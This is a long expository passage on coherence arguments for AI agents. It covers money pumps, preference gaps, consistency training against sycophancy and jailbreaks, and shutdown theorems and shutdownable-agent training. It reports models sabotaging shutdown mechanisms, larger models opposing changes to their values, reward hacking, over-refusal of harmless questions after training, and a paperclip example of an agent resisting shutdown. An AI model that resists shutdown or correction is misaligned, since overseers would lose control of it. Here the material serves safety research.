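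His most persuasive example is a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving lives. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the hospital could use ten more machines, buying the transplant instead saves one life rather than thirty. To avoid such waste, the administrator has to choose the options that save the most lives per dollar until the money runs out. An observer could then describe the administrator as putting a consistent price on a life, even if the administrator would be horrified at the idea. The description is only approximate when an option costs more than the money that remains.

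The hospital example is stronger than the fruit example because it doesn't require a trader. Any agent that divides limited money, time or computing power among several aims, but trades those aims off at inconsistent rates, could achieve more of one and no less of the others by dividing its resources differently.

The argument that AI will become consistent depends on what developers and markets will do. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) sets it out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* before criticising it. Developers work to make their systems competent, companies and users keep the systems that perform best, and AI will probably help to train better AI. If wasting resources makes a system less competent, these pressures should push AI towards consistency. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that a machine far more capable than people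 would make no wasteful choices that people could detect, so it would look coherent to them.

One weak point in this view is its assumption that agents will correct their faults. *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's paper, objects that an agent may be exploitable without being driven to do anything about it. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, therefore makes the weaker claim that the losses create a pressure towards coherence. This pressure could act in three ways, none of which is certain to succeed: an agent might notice its own inconsistency and fix it, the people or processes that produce agents might favour consistent ones, or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones.

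Grace gives the example of an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes but is valid only in the evening. The assistant wants the user to have both a good membership and money, but it weighs these aims differently in different comparisons. Both the assistant and whoever built it have a reason to change this.

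According to AI Impacts, before an agent makes its preferences consistent, it must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make the problem a priority, and be able to alter its own preferences. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change, instead of concluding that a series of good trades must have been worth the money. If any of these conditions fails, the pressure to become consistent may achieve nothing. Grace points out that people still make the inconsistent choices that Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She adds that this is weak evidence about machines, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long.

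In tests, larger language models produce fewer preference cycles, but labels can still sway their choices. Models therefore seem to be under some pressure to become consistent, but they are not fully consistent yet. These results do not show whether the disadvantages of inconsistency contributed to the improvement.

### An agent that sees the trades coming

The fruit trader relies on the agent treating each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that the agent knows all three offers in advance and works backwards. If it ever holds the pear, it will pay to get the apple, so swapping the quince for the pear would leave it with the apple and seven coins. It would rather have the quince and nine coins, so it would keep the quince. Knowing this, it buys the quince and refuses to trade again. It has spent one coin to get a fruit it prefers to the one it started with.

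Gustafsson agrees that the ordinary money pump is unconvincing for this reason. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. He therefore uses a different set of offers, which defeats an agent that plans ahead. The trader announces three offers and says that the dealing ends as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay one coin and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for the pear.
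3. Swap the apple for the quince.

The agent again works backwards. If it reaches the offer of a quince, it will accept, because it prefers quinces to apples. Refusing the pear would therefore mean ending up with the quince, so it would take the pear, which it prefers. Refusing to pay the coin would therefore mean ending up with the pear. It prefers the apple to the pear, even after paying a coin, so it pays. It has paid to keep an apple that it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers, as an agent that ranked apples first, pears second and quinces third would have done.

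In this case, the agent loses money because it plans ahead, correctly predicts what it would do later, and pays to avoid doing it. Gustafsson shows that, with a longer series of offers, such an agent could pay over $1,000,000 at the start, provided that small changes in price would not alter its preferences.

The agent could escape by deciding to refuse everything and sticking to that decision. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) concludes that nobody can exploit an agent that sticks to its plans like this, though it argues that rationality does not require agents to do so. Gustafsson objects that the agent would have to turn down the quince at the end even though it prefers the quince, all things considered. He thinks choosing against one's own preference is irrational.

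His objection works better against philosophers who defend cyclic preferences than as a prediction about machines, because a developer could write a program that keeps its commitments whether or not a philosopher would call it rational. But when the program refuses the quince, it acts as if it preferred the apple, so it avoids the loss by behaving, during the deal, like an agent without cyclic preferences.

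### Preference gaps and the missing theorem

An expected utility maximiser's preferences must be complete, with no gaps, as well as free of cycles. Some writers on AI safety appeal to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose work Bales discusses, argues that no such theorem exists.

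People most often have von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in mind. *AI prediction case study 5*, for instance, describes it as a proof that other agents can be exploited. But the theorem is not about losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. Roughly, it shows that an agent avoids them exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances it might face. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

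Some critics reply that this dispute is only about wording, since every theorem has assumptions and a short description in English leaves some of them out. They can point to a simple theorem that does start from money pumps. It describes an agent by the amount it would pay to move from any situation to any other, and proves that if no trader can pump money out of the agent, its preferences contain no cycles. However, an agent with a price for every move has no preference gaps, so the theorem assumes completeness. Leaving out that assumption matters because completeness is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

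Without a theorem, the case for completeness depends on a money pump against agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has a concert ticket and cannot rank it against a signed book, even if one costs a few coins more. A trader offers the book for the ticket, then offers the ticket back for the book and a coin. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it might accept both and end up with its ticket and one coin fewer. It might also stop after the first swap and keep the book.

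Thornley proposes a rule for such an agent: never take an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. When the agent accepted the book, it turned down keeping its ticket. Paying a coin to get the ticket back would be worse than that, so the rule forbids it and the agent keeps the book. The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if it knows what offers are coming and its strict preferences are transitive. An agent that plans ahead moves on to a later choice only if something available there is no worse than what it is giving up, and the rule always allows it to choose that option.

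Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. Once the ticket has gone, he argues, it is a sunk cost, and only the options that remain should guide the choice. On his view, a careful agent would refuse the first swap, since the swap might lead to a loss and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to its ticket. But a trader can exploit such caution with four offers, made in order until the agent accepts one:

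1. Pay one coin and keep the ticket.
2. Pay two coins and keep the ticket.
3. Swap the ticket for the book.
4. Swap the ticket for a copy of the book with a torn cover.

If the agent is offered the torn copy, it might accept or refuse, because it cannot rank the torn copy against the ticket. Refusing the good copy therefore risks ending up with the torn one and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the good copy, so it takes the good copy. If it refuses to pay two coins, then, it will end up with the good copy, which it cannot rank against having the ticket and two fewer coins, so it might pay or refuse. Refusing to pay one coin therefore risks paying two, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to having the ticket and one fewer coin. So the careful agent pays a coin to keep its own ticket.

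Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. An agent that follows it will not pay two coins after refusing to pay one, or take the torn copy after refusing the good one, so it can refuse every offer and keep its ticket. Whether the pump works depends on whether the agent may consider its past refusals. Gustafsson's answer is about rationality. Even if his view is right, a program that stores a list of its refusals would escape the pump.

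Critics have two further answers. The first is that the rule gradually fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences. Every refusal limits what the agent can accept later, so it ends up acting much like an agent that picked a complete ranking at random and stuck to it. This seems right for a long series of related offers, but critics who argue this way concede that the agent can begin with gaps and lose nothing.

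Their other answer involves a coin toss that decides which choice the agent faces. On heads, the agent chooses between taking the book and paying a coin for the ticket. On tails, it chooses between the free ticket and the torn copy. An agent with gaps might pay for the ticket on heads and take the torn copy on tails. It would have done better by planning to take the book on heads and the free ticket on tails. That plan also gives an even chance of a book or a ticket, but the book is undamaged and the ticket is free. The rule does not help, because the agent has not turned anything down before the toss.

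Thornley replies that chance can also leave an agent with complete preferences worse off than if it had chosen differently. That is true, but it does not fully answer the example, because the agent could have seen before the toss that one plan was better. A better defence is that the agent can avoid the bad combination by planning ahead, without ranking the ticket against the book. The critics have shown that preference gaps can require more planning, but not that they make a loss unavoidable. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model how an AI will behave, but does not argue the point in detail. The question matters in practice because some researchers, including Thornley, want to build agents with preference gaps so that the agents will accept shutdown.

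### Which conditions the pumps support

Gustafsson defends all four axioms, but the arguments are not equally strong, and some depend on others.

| Condition | What the agent loses | Other axioms the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No preference cycles | A certain loss | None |
| Completeness | A certain loss, if it ignores what it has turned down | None |
| Transitivity in full | A certain loss | Completeness |
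| Independence | A certain loss | Completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | A fixed payment to avoid a tiny risk | The other three |

Full transitivity also covers indifference. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If taste is all that matters, the drinker is indifferent in the first two comparisons but not in the third. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson's argument against them assumes that preferences are complete, so anyone who rejects completeness can also reject that argument. Rejecting completeness does not undermine the money-pump argument against strict cycles.

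The argument for continuity does not show that an agent that breaks this axiom is certain to lose. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 1% chance of disaster, and just as much to avoid a 0.01% chance or any smaller one. Bales thinks a capable AI might well behave like this, for example if it regarded some outcome as infinitely bad.

People also seem to take some conditions more seriously than others. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which participants said which rules they wanted their choices to follow and then chose between lotteries. When the experimenters pointed out conflicts, participants could change their choices, give up the rule, or leave both as they were. They tended to correct their choices when they had broken transitivity, or the rule that adding a third option should not affect a choice between two others. There was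 no robust sign that they did so for the independence axiom. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the rule about third options, but did not retest transitivity. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise breaches of the more complicated rules. If so, some agents might never notice such breaches, and so never correct them.

Money pumps therefore give more reason to care about the cycle rate than about any other score that researchers collect from language models. The larger conclusion about expected utility depends on completeness, which researchers cannot test with forced choices.

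### Could be exploited, or is exploited

Gustafsson holds that if a set of preferences would force an agent to behave irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm, but a developer deciding whether to spend money on making an agent consistent has to consider how likely such a situation is.

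Bales argues that agents with inconsistent preferences are often in little danger of being exploited. Someone who wants to exploit an agent's preferences has to know what they are, want to take advantage of them, and be able to supply the goods. If an agent's preferences form a cycle involving a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from the cycle. There are also usually other ways to take advantage of an agent, such as lying to it or threatening it, and consistent preferences don't protect against these.

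Full coherence also has drawbacks. An agent could spend the effort of removing inconsistencies on something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better. No real system can do enough computation to maximise expected utility exactly over a detailed description of the world. An AI with cyclic preferences might even have reason not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, any consistent successor must lack at least one of those preferences. A successor that lacked the preference for C over A might pay to replace C with A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

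Company boards suggest that an organisation can function despite cyclic preferences. Even if every member's rankings are consistent, majority voting can produce a cycle, just as a majority count of one person's changing answers can. Boards face strong competition and many still decide by majority vote, presumably because nobody exploits the cycles often enough to matter or because voting has other advantages. Bales offers this as suggestive evidence only, and the comparison with AI is limited because a trader cannot rehearse a negotiation with a company's board, but can put thousands of questions to a copy of a publicly available model and look for cycles before making an offer. Bales also notes that an adversary with access to an AI's source code might find some kinds of exploitation easier.

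Bales concludes that competitive pressure will probably make AI systems behave somewhat more like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. On this view, a shopping agent should become consistent about prices and delivery times long before it becomes consistent about kayaks and asteroid strikes. It could also have cyclic preferences among outcomes it never trades and lose no money as a result.

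## The view that consistency is a condition of trust

An inconsistency that costs an agent nothing can still matter to the people who rely on it, because they need some idea of what it will do next. Ajayi and colleagues start from this point. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust an agent that acts on its own, people must be confident that it will choose acceptably in situations where nobody has checked it.
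2. Their evidence is how it has chosen in other situations.
3. Those choices reveal little about new situations unless the agent's values are coherent, so that its response to one set of reasons indicates its response to related ones.
4. Even then, the evidence is reassuring only if the values are reasonable, meaning that they fall within the range that a society of people with different outlooks can accept.
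5. So trust requires values that are both reasonable and coherent.

On this view, coherence is necessary for trust but not sufficient. The agent that empties strangers' bank accounts has coherent values, and anyone who has watched it rob one person can predict that it will rob the next. A low consistency score is a reason to distrust an agent, and a high score only removes that reason. Ajayi and colleagues call coherence only "probably a necessary precondition" for agents that people can trust to act safely in conditions unlike their training.

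The third step is the most doubtful, because an agent can be predictable without being coherent. Tversky's employer has cyclic preferences, yet anyone who knows the three-point rule can predict every hiring decision. A coherent agent can also surprise people who have seen only a few of its choices, since many utility functions will fit those few. Ajayi and colleagues could reply that people rarely know an agent's rule and have to generalise from examples, which is easier when the agent's values are coherent. That seems right, but it makes coherence helpful for prediction, not necessary.

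People also usually trust an agent for a particular purpose. The scheduling assistant with cyclic preferences among meeting times always stops when someone tells it to, so people can trust it to stop. A defender of the argument can reply that the assistant is consistent in the respect that matters, but then testers should measure how consistently it obeys instructions to stop, rather than its general coherence.

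### Penalising breaches of the axioms

If trust requires coherence, developers might want to train models to be coherent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that scores from their seven-step ladders could one day be used as a reward signal. The MIT economist Isaiah Andrews makes a more general proposal in *Revealed Rationality* (2026).

Developers usually need human ratings or known correct answers to tell a model which of its responses are good. Andrews points out that a consistency check needs neither, because it only compares the model's answers with each other. He relies on theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which show that an agent obeys certain axioms if and only if some objective could account for its choices. Their axioms cover every possible comparison, so he uses related theorems that apply to a limited set of recorded choices.

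One of his penalties uses shopping decisions:

1. Give the model a role, a budget and a list of prices, and ask what it would buy. Repeat this with different prices.
2. Whenever the model could have afforded another of the recorded baskets, infer that it likes the one it bought at least as much. If the other basket would have left money over, infer that it strictly prefers the one it bought.
3. Look for contradictions, in which these inferences lead from one basket back to itself and at least one of them is strict.
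4. If there are any, multiply every budget in step 2 by a number $e$ below 1, so that fewer baskets count as affordable. Find the largest $e$ at which no contradictions remain.
5. The penalty is $1 - e$. If there were no contradictions to begin with, it is 0.

Suppose an agent has $12 to spend each week:

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What the agent buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
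|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 5 coffees, 2 teas | $9 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 5 teas | $9 |

Each week the agent could have bought the other basket and had $3 left over, so its choices imply that it strictly prefers each basket to the other. If the budgets were cut to $9, the other basket would use up all the money, and the agent could be indifferent between the two. So $e$ is 9/12, or 0.75, and the penalty is 0.25.

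Andrews also proposes a penalty for inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 60%. It should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains, and 30 cents for one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. It would then spend 60 cents and be certain to get back only 50.

When developers describe the same problem in several ways, Andrews counts contradictions between the model's answers towards the penalty, so his method can detect sensitivity to wording as well as cycles. He does not train a model with it, however, and simple problems might leave little to correct. In an earlier experiment he reports, GPT-3.5 had an average $e$ above 0.997 on budget problems with only two goods. He expects richer problems to reveal more inconsistency.

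Andrews concedes that "coherence is not sufficient for good behavior", since the beliefs and goals behind a model's choices could both be terrible. He therefore wants developers to use the penalties alongside other training signals.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general case for training models to be consistent, and they add the same safeguard. One version of their training objective is

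$$\max_{\theta}\;\Bigl[\,\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how good its individual answers are, $\phi$ measures how well its answers $y$ to a set of related questions $x$ fit together, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to consistency. Without $\mathcal{L}$, a model could often satisfy $\phi$ trivially, for example by giving the same reply to everything.

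### Training models to ignore hints and disguises

Researchers have already trained models to keep their factual answers and refusals consistent when a prompt is reframed, but not their preferences between outcomes. This consistency training mainly targets sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's opinion even when it is wrong, and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, for example as a scene in a film script, so that the model will comply.

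Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method that later studies build on. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo a question and recorded its answer. Then they added a hint to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. They chose the hinted option at random, so they didn't need to know which answer was correct.

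A hint towards a wrong answer made the model choose that answer 23 percentage points more often before training and 3 points more often after it. Chua and colleagues also trained a control model on its own answers without any hints, and it still showed an effect of 16 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from pairing the original answers with the hinted questions. Training on these pairs weakened most of the eight other biases they tested but barely changed the model's sensitivity to option order, which also distorts forced-choice tests.

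Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models. They also tried a second version, which trains the model's internal state while it reads the altered prompt to resemble its state when it reads the plain one. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| What the test measured | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on internal states |
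|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Answered plain exam questions correctly | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Complied with harmful requests, first test | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Complied with harmful requests, second test | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answered harmless questions that look harmful, first test | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answered harmless questions that look harmful, second test | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

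The effect on sycophancy was small because Gemini already resisted most suggestions. Gemma 3 27B improved from 67.8% to about 80% with either version and did no worse on the exam questions.

Training on answers nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests in the first test, but it made the model refuse many more harmless ones. Irpan and colleagues tested this with harmless questions that look dangerous, so ordinary users would probably see fewer needless refusals. They expect that adding harmless requests to the training would reduce these refusals, but they did not try it.

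In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) reduced the side effects in another way. They let the model write its own answer to the altered prompt instead of training it to copy recorded answers. A frozen copy of the original model, given the plain prompt, then scores how likely it would have been to write each word of that answer.

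Across three models, the new method reduced the rate at which they gave the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the older method reduced it to 11.2%. Training gpt-oss-20b against jailbreaks with the older method also lowered its accuracy to below 10% on three tests of general ability. The new method preserved much more of that accuracy.

### Where the good answers come from

Consistency only requires the answers to match. A model that refuses a harmful request in both plain and disguised form is consistent, and so is a model that complies with both. Consistency training made models safer because researchers had decided which answer was better. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one. They warn that without this filter, the same method could make a model consistently unsafe.

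Han and colleagues show why this decision matters. To reduce sycophancy, they trained models to answer as if the extra text were absent. In another experiment, the longer prompt was the better one because it included a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, so they trained models to answer as if the prompt included it. They acknowledge that the method cannot work if no prompt makes the original model behave well.

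Irpan and colleagues also ran a comparison that helps to separate the two possible causes of the improvement. They trained models on suitable answers written by older models, so the models were no longer learning to agree with themselves. After Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 67.8% to 11.2% on the first test and from 47.2% to 13.9% on the second. It also answered more of the harmless questions than it did after training on its own answers. On the first harmful-request test, Gemma 3 4B complied 3.9% of the time after training on an older model's refusals, compared with 33.7% after training on its own.

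For harmful requests, much of the gain therefore seems to come from having good refusals to copy, whichever model wrote them. For sycophancy, however, using answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic and cut its exam score from 90.3% to 66.4%. A model's own answers can therefore be a better reference than those of a much weaker model.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the reference may be bad. They first trained models to misbehave in specific ways, then gave them consistency training. In sycophantic models, training on internal states raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 19 percentage points, and only two of 20 runs reduced it. Training on answers raised it by 10 points, though the results varied enough that this could be chance. Africa and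 Mani attribute the contrast with Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting point of their own models, which often gave sycophantic answers even to the plain prompts, so the training reinforced the fault.

The same two methods did not always make bad behaviour worse. They cut reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, by 55 and 49 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens habits that are already stable and weakens erratic ones. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely. If this is right, consistency training is most dangerous in a model with a settled bad habit, and such a model would probably also do well on a consistency test.

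Even with a good reference, a model may learn to ignore things it should take into account. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of the training on two small models. They took questions that the models got wrong without a hint, and added a hint towards either the right answer or another wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of hint about equally. They then trained the models on answers that took account of whether the hint was right, but the main effect was a smaller reduction for both kinds.

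Whether ignoring a hint is a fault depends on who gives it. A stranger's guess is poor evidence, but a doctor's opinion about a diagnosis is good evidence, and including it changes the question. Under the trust argument, an agent must respond to similar reasons in similar ways, which is more demanding than giving the same answer whatever the user says.

The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. Gupta and colleagues placed every training hint before the question. When they tested the models with hints at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Someone who had tested those models only with hints at the beginning would have trusted them too much. Varying the position of the hints during training made one of the methods work on hints at the end of the prompt too, but on the larger model it halved the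 benefit for hints at the beginning.

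## The view that consistency is a warning sign

The argument about trust treats coherence as necessary for a good agent, but some safety researchers see it as necessary for the most dangerous kind. To do serious harm on purpose, an agent has to pursue the same bad goal in every situation and choose each step to serve it. If its aims changed with the wording of a question, it would keep undoing its own work.

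A consistent agent with a bad goal would also be harder to correct. An assistant that is trying to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it that goal, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. It has a similar reason to stop people changing its goals, since it might then no longer try to fetch coffee.

People who accept all this can still disagree about how to interpret a high consistency score from an agent whose goals they do not know. Ajayi and colleagues think the score removes one reason for distrust. Those who hold the warning view think it is a reason to find out the agent's goals, because the agent will probably pursue them effectively.

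### What GPT-4o appeared to value

Mazeika and colleagues tried to find out what models were after. Having fitted utilities to forced choices, they worked out how much of one thing a model would give up for another. They described outcomes as some number $N$ of a thing $X$, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $b_X$ is the utility of a single unit, and $a_X$ measures how strongly utility depends on quantity. Suppose one Japanese life has a utility 2.3 higher than one American life, and $a_X$ for American lives is 1. Then $e^{2.3}$, or about ten, American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life.

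That is roughly the rate they reported for GPT-4o. They also found that its choices implied trading about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and placing the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans. A model whose choices imply such rates may deny them when asked directly.

Other results were less alarming. Larger models were generally more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI power through physical force, although some capable models were exceptions. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without force, and this preference did not change with model size.

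The exchange rates are less reliable than they look because $a_X$ is in the exponent of the formula for the rate. If the gap between the two lives stays at 2.3 but $a_X$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the rate rises from 10 to about 100. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore appear to value some lives far more than others. The rates also depend on the strength of a model's preferences, which *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found to be much less stable than their ranking. So the results are good evidence that GPT-4o did not value all lives equally, but weaker evidence for any particular rate.

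Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models would accept changes to their values. For pairs of outcomes that a model ranked one way, they described a future in which it ranked them the other way and measured how much the model disliked that future. Larger models were more opposed to a reversal when the two outcomes were further apart in their current ranking. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as a decline in corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction.

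They add that this does not show that present-day models actively resist changes. There are two further reasons for caution. A model that answers at random has no clear ranking to defend, so it will look more corrigible than a model with settled preferences, and this may explain some of the trend. Some of the reversals would also be terrible, such as coming to prefer an asteroid strike to a fall in poverty, and most people would want a model to dislike that idea. The safety question is whether a model would let authorised people change its values, and the test did not give models a chance to stop them.

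Mazeika and colleagues still see a use for consistent values, because people can measure them and then change them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Why a consistent agent might interfere with its off switch

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states the worry about correction precisely. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that show why this is difficult.

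The first result concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. The proof assumes little more than that the agent thinks one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of the outcome it favours, though it also assumes that interfering has no downside for the agent.

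This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build if its preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can run for a short or long time, and in either case it can discover from zero to five facts. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the running time is the same.

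If the agent were indifferent between a short run with three facts and each of two long runs, one with two facts and one with three, transitivity would make it indifferent between the long runs. But it prefers three facts to two, so each short run can tie with at most one long run. At most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run can therefore be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about how long it runs, and so a motive to interfere with the button.

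Interfering usually takes time and resources, and the third theorem deals with this cost. Write $\langle 4, 4 \rangle$ for a run in which the agent discovers four facts today and four tomorrow, and suppose that:

1. the agent prefers $\langle 4, 4 \rangle$ to discovering four facts today and then shutting down;
2. the agent is patient enough to prefer $\langle 3, 7 \rangle$ to $\langle 4, 4 \rangle$.

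By transitivity, the agent prefers $\langle 3, 7 \rangle$ to four facts and a shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to still be running tomorrow. If it instead prefers the shutdown, a similar argument shows that it will give something up to cause it. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley objects that nobody can currently be confident that this dislike is strong and general enough to hold in every likely situation.

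There is some evidence that current models resist shutdown. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe an experiment in which researchers warned models that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions and should outrank a user's message. An agent protecting a stable goal would have no obvious reason to resist more in that case, so the resistance seems partly due to how the instruction was presented.

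A model may also ignore a request because it doubts where the request came from. *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses this by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and giving the agent a way to check a request's signature. One reason agents gave for carrying on was that the task took priority.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Completeness is one of the conditions behind Thornley's second and third theorems, so they might not apply to an agent with preference gaps. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a particular pattern of gaps. The agent has preferences between courses of action that run for the same length of time before shutdown, but it has none between courses of different lengths and chooses between those at random. The fact-finder would always take a short run with five facts over a short run with four, but would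 choose at random between a short run with five facts and a long run with any number.

In practice, an agent rarely knows how long it will run, so it chooses between gambles over different run lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent with these preference gaps would not give anything up to shift the odds from one length to another. He compares it to a customer who gets a free ice cream, with a wheel deciding the flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours has no reason to slip the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

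Suppose that training goes wrong and the agent cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down, and resisting would cost it one paperclip:

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Chance that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown without weighing the 10% and 90% probabilities.

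One choice will not always be better at every length, so Thornley derives a more general rule. The agent chooses $X$ over $Y$ if

$$\sum_l u(X_l) > \sum_l u(Y_l)$$

where $u(X_l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ given that the run has length $l$. This is expected utility with the probabilities of the different lengths removed. If utility is the number of paperclips, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 and resisting scores 0 + 2. The rule also lets the agent invest. If one plan earns its user $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 later, the first scores 1 + 1 and the second scores 0 + 3, so the agent picks the second.

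Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lengths would not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent never treats any length as impossible. If it did, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept absurd bets. Resisting and allowing shutdown therefore lead to the same set of possible lengths with different odds, so the agent follows the rule instead of choosing at random.

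The guarantee fails in some cases. The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because that was the best site. It might also treat surviving an attempt at resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make ten paperclips in the late case. Resisting would then score 0 + 10, against 1 + 3 for not resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail. This reply relies on the agent reasoning about evidence in just the expected way.

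### Training the gap into an agent

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tried to train agents with these preferences. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins of different values. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown, so an agent could choose a short run or a long one.

The agent played each grid 32 times without being able to remember earlier rounds. A coin of value $c$ earned a reward of

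$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

In this formula, $i$ is the round number, $a$ is how many earlier rounds had the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant, which was 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the short run in each of the first four rounds, choosing it again in the fifth multiplies the reward by 0.81, while choosing the long run multiplies it by about 1.23. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between the two lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

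Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. They scored all the agents for usefulness and neutrality on new grids or new descriptions. Usefulness is the share of the coins available at the agent's chosen length that it collects. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, the score runs from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (each half the time). PPO and A2C are two standard training algorithms.

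| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent (PPO) | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
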